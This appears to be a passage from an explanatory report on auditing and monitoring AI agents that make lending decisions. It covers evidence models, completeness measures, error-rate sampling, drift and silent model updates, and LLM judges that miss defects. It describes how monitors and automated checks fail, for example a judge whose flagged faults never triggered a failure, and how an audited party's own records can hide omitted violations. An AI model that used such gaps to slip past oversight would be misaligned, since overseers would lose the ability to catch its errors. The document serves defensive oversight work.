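| Contradicted | The payment system shows a loan at 3.2, and a complete approval log has no senior approval for it |
| Supported | Every such loan in complete payment records has a matching senior approval |
| Undecidable | The bank has lost the approval log for one of the days |

One exception contradicts a claim that every loan followed a rule, but supporting the claim takes evidence about every loan. Zhao proves that records written only by the audited party cannot support such a claim, because that party could leave out a violation and its records would look the same as if none had occurred. The proof depends on simplifying assumptions, such as an accurate second source. Zhao illustrates the method with an invented case about emails and has not tested it.

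Even a complete record of permissions does not show what happened next, so a logged approval does not prove that the bank paid out the loan. In Shaw's tests, the software recorded 287 decisions that the client never received and another 4,548 that arrived too late.

### Two designs for audit evidence

Brömme (2026), in *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes*, offers a way to state how far each record can be trusted. Every claim names the event, the property claimed, the mechanism that supports it, the assumptions behind it, its limits and the threat it addresses. Some of the model's 14 kinds of claim would apply to the loan like this:

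| Mechanism | What it supports | What the bank must assume | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash of the lending policy | The stored policy is the one the bank hashed | The bank kept the file in the same format | Whether the policy was in force |
| Hash lodged with an outside service | The hash existed by a certain time | The service is reliable | When the officer made the decision |
| Officer's digital signature | The officer's key signed the approval | Nobody else could use the key | Whether the officer read the accounts |
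| Log entry | The event passed through the logger | Nothing can bypass the logger unnoticed | Whether other events are missing |

Brömme also proposes a measure of how complete the records are, C = M / N, where N is the number of events that should have left a record and M is the number that did. If the payment system shows that the bank paid out 400 loans above 3.0, and 396 have a recorded senior approval, C is 0.99 and the bank has four loans to investigate. The bank must take N from a source other than the agent's log. Otherwise the four loans could be missing from N as well as M, and C would be 1.

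Brömme has not tried this conceptual model on a working system, and acknowledges that it leaves open who checks an AI auditor that stores its findings in the system it audits.

Tallam's five-plane architecture has a similar aim but produces evidence as part of controlling each action. One "plane", or layer, decides whether an action may go ahead. The other four enforce the decision through the network, user identities, the computers involved and the data. Together they produce one record for each decision that lists the chain of people and agents who passed on the authority, the policy clauses, the decision and what each layer did.

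Tallam distinguishes this from logging, where programmers choose what to record, mostly for debugging. Audit records should have a fixed structure, cover every decision, reveal alterations and remain useful when some are missing. To remain useful despite gaps, each record refers to related ones. If the approval record for the manufacturer's loan is missing, the payment record still points to it, so an auditor knows it is missing and can list what might have happened.

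Tallam tested reconstruction from partial records on 1,000 invented workflows, and it never ruled out an action that had taken place. The test covered only the program that makes decisions and keeps records, with the agent and enforcement simulated. It did not examine whether the records would be complete in a real bank.

### Why agents leave less evidence than rule engines

A rule engine is a program that decides by fixed rules. Solozobov (2026), in *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty*, compares the evidence that different designs produce automatically, without extra logging:

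| Evidence | Rule engine | Rules with machine learning | Multi-agent language model system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context of the decision | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Logic | Yes | Yes | No |
| Boundary, such as a threshold | Yes | Yes | No |
| Signs of the decision's quality | Yes | Partly | No |
| Overrides and escalations | Yes | Yes | No |
| Time and order of events | Partly | Partly | Partly |
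| Fully available | 5 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 0 of 6 |

Ordinary machine learning with human review scores one out of six. Agents leave inadequate evidence of a decision because they split it into many smaller ones, scatter the records among themselves and leave it unclear who was responsible for the result. A rule engine that refuses a junior approval at 3.2 records the rule, the threshold and the result. If one agent asks another to "check whether this is within policy", the records may show the message and the reply but no threshold.

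One researcher assigned these scores by judging designs, without running experiments. They cover systems in which a coordinating agent delegates work to other agents, and exclude simpler agents with tightly fixed steps. A lending agent behind a gate would probably score higher, because the gate records the threshold and every escalation. Solozobov proposes additions, such as linked records of each delegation, that would leave four properties partly available, but nobody has built or tested them.

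Solozobov also warns that a complete archive may hide wrong decisions. If the debt database stops updating, the bank will record an outdated debt, and a risky loan that looks safe will leave the same kind of record as a safe one.

### Sampling finished decisions

Monitoring after deployment is used to find problems across many decisions. The simplest method is to have experts check a random sample, but finding no errors in the sample is weaker evidence of reliability than it seems.

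Suppose the bank's agents make 100,000 decisions and experts find no errors in 300 of them, chosen at random. If the true error rate is p, the chance of finding none is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. At an error rate of 1%, this is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. At 95% confidence, the sample therefore rules out only rates above about 1%, and as many as 1,000 of the 100,000 decisions could be wrong. The "rule of three" gives the same limit more quickly, as 3 divided by the sample size. With reviews at $80 each:

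| Decisions checked, with no errors found | Highest plausible error rate | Possible errors in 100,000 decisions | Cost of reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 1,000 | $24,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 | $240,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 | $2.4 million |

These limits assume that the experts notice every error. If they notice only 60%, a clean sample of 300 is compatible with an error rate of about 1.7%.

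A random sample may also contain few of the cases most likely to go wrong. If 5,000 of the files include two versions of a policy, a sample of 300 would contain about 15 of them. The bank could instead check 150 of these files and 150 others, but it must then weight the results by each group's share of all files, as *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) advises. If the bank finds 15 errors in the first group and none in the second, the estimated error rate is 0.05 × 10% + 0.95 × 0% = 0.5%. The unweighted rate of 15 out of 300, or 5%, would be ten times too high.

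*Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026) reports the results of such reviews for a live customer-support agent. In a trial, experts found at least one error in 9.3% of the agent's consultations, compared with 25.9% in the control group. After launch, they found errors in 1,644 of 13,615 reviewed consultations, or 12.07%. The higher rate does not show that the agent got worse, since the cases and samples may have differed between the two periods. Few of the errors may have been serious, as the rate of critical errors in the expert assessment was 0.7%. The company recorded no operational incidents in about five weeks of monitoring after launch, and the agent stayed within its time limit. A bank that monitored only crashes and delays would therefore miss errors like these.

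Reviews can also look for faults without measuring how common they are. *MATRI* (2026) describes weekly reviews of a maternal health assistant that look for recurring failures, such as missed emergencies. A bank needs both kinds of review, because reviewing suspicious files finds more faults but gives no error rate for the rest.

### Signs of drift

Drift is a change in the system's behaviour, or in the cases it receives, after the organisation has tested it. *RADE* (2026) measures the effect of an update as the share of requests for which the old and new versions choose different outcomes. If the bank runs its 200 old files through both versions and 12 outcomes change, the share is 6%. An agent's decisions vary even without an update, so the bank should first run the old version twice to see how many outcomes change by chance. The measure does not detect a change in the reason for an outcome,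 such as when both versions refuse a request but on different grounds.

A bank may not know that a supplier has updated its model. *Silent Updates* (2026) warns that the model in use may no longer be the one described in the compliance documents. In May 2026, *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) found a clear effect in eight runs with a date-stamped version of GPT-4o. In June, the same test on the same named version found no effect in any of eight runs, and the paper concludes that a silent update is the only plausible cause. A bank should therefore rerun its old files on a schedule as well as after announced updates.

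For live cases, software can compare current figures, such as the share of loans the agent refers or the average ratio, with past ones. An unusual figure is only a reason to investigate. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), a literature review, notes that real shifts are hard to tell from seasonal patterns and noise. In a simulation described in *Recursive Governance* (2026), a monitor flagged all seven agents with drift and none of the ten sound ones, but the drift was 3.3 to 8.3 times the alarm threshold.

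Some serious errors produce no drift. If a bank changes a limit and an agent keeps applying the old one, every statistic about the agent's behaviour will look normal. In much the same way, monitoring missed an outdated policy in the identity-checking system that Guda and colleagues deployed.

### Alerts and checks by a second model

Automatic alerts can keep the work manageable, but a short list of alerts does not mean there are few errors. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (Boston, Hanson and colleagues, 2026) reports on 220 monitored runs, using synthetic files, of an early-stage agent that checked audit documents. The monitors produced 10,453 findings, and fixed rules sent 243 of them, about 2%, to people. But the monitors could not distinguish files with planted errors from clean ones, because faults in the connections between the system's parts masked the difference.

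A second model can read far more cases than people can, yet *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a survey by Pan and colleagues in which 74% of deployed systems relied mainly on human evaluation. Automatic checks can miss defects, however. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) used generated conversations to study the automatic quality check on a deployed agent that takes food and drink orders. The check flagged none of 100 conversations, in which human reviewers confirmed 23 defects.

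The judging model often flagged the problems, noting a suspected fault in 125 of a set of 220 conversations. Its scoring form had categories only for the customer's intent, the brand's tone of voice and personalisation, so it scored 113 of 114 notes about order confirmations and shopping carts under tone of voice. The final pass-or-fail check did not use these scores. A conversation failed only if the agent crashed or failed a fixed test.

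When errors are rare, an LLM judge that approves everything will agree with human reviewers most of the time while missing every error, so high agreement does not show that a judge catches errors. *HealthAdminBench* (2026) reports that its judge agreed with human reviewers 93.3% of the time. The test used equal numbers of passes and failures, which avoids this problem, but the result does not show how many errors the judge would miss in ordinary work. A bank should measure the share of known errors that the judge catches, as it would for an officer.

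A second model can still be useful. In *Comparative Analysis of Agent Evaluation Frameworks* (2026), automated checks exposed nine failures that a human reviewer had passed, including valid database queries that used the wrong filter. In Huyut's simulated bank, a reviewer that used the same model as the agent cut rule violations from 9.6% to 6.4%. It did not reduce violations of the time limit for withdrawing from a loan, perhaps because it made the same mistakes with dates as the agent.

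### Cost, privacy and unread records

In Shaw's system, keeping complete records took about 45% of the server's time per decision, and one customer's agents could make about 58 decisions a second on a laptop. That rate could be a problem for card payments but hardly for loans, since even with 50 tool calls per loan, 100,000 loans a year would average one call every six seconds. Expert reviews are likely to cost more than record-keeping, as the table of sample sizes shows.

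Privacy is a stronger objection. Theodorakopoulos and Theodoropoulou warn that detailed records increase the amount of sensitive data an organisation holds and can become a target for attackers. The manufacturer's record could include its accounts, its customers' names and its owner's tax returns. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) encrypts the contents and can disclose single events to an auditor, though it is not designed to guarantee that every event reaches the recorder. The bank can also store documents separately and put only their hashes in the chain. If it later deletes a document, the chain will still verify, but nobody will be able to check what the agent read. The bank should therefore restrict access early and delete documents only once a dispute about the loan is no longer likely.

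No officer could read five million tool calls a year, but software can match every payment with an approval and every approval with the policy in force, leaving people to read the mismatches and a random sample. Unread records are also useful in a later dispute, provided they were complete when they were made.

A full archive can give managers confidence in checks that nobody carries out. The records contained all 125 of the ordering agent's notes about suspected faults, and none of them triggered a failure. The bank can test for this by regularly adding a payment without a matching approval to a copy of its records and measuring how long someone takes to report it.
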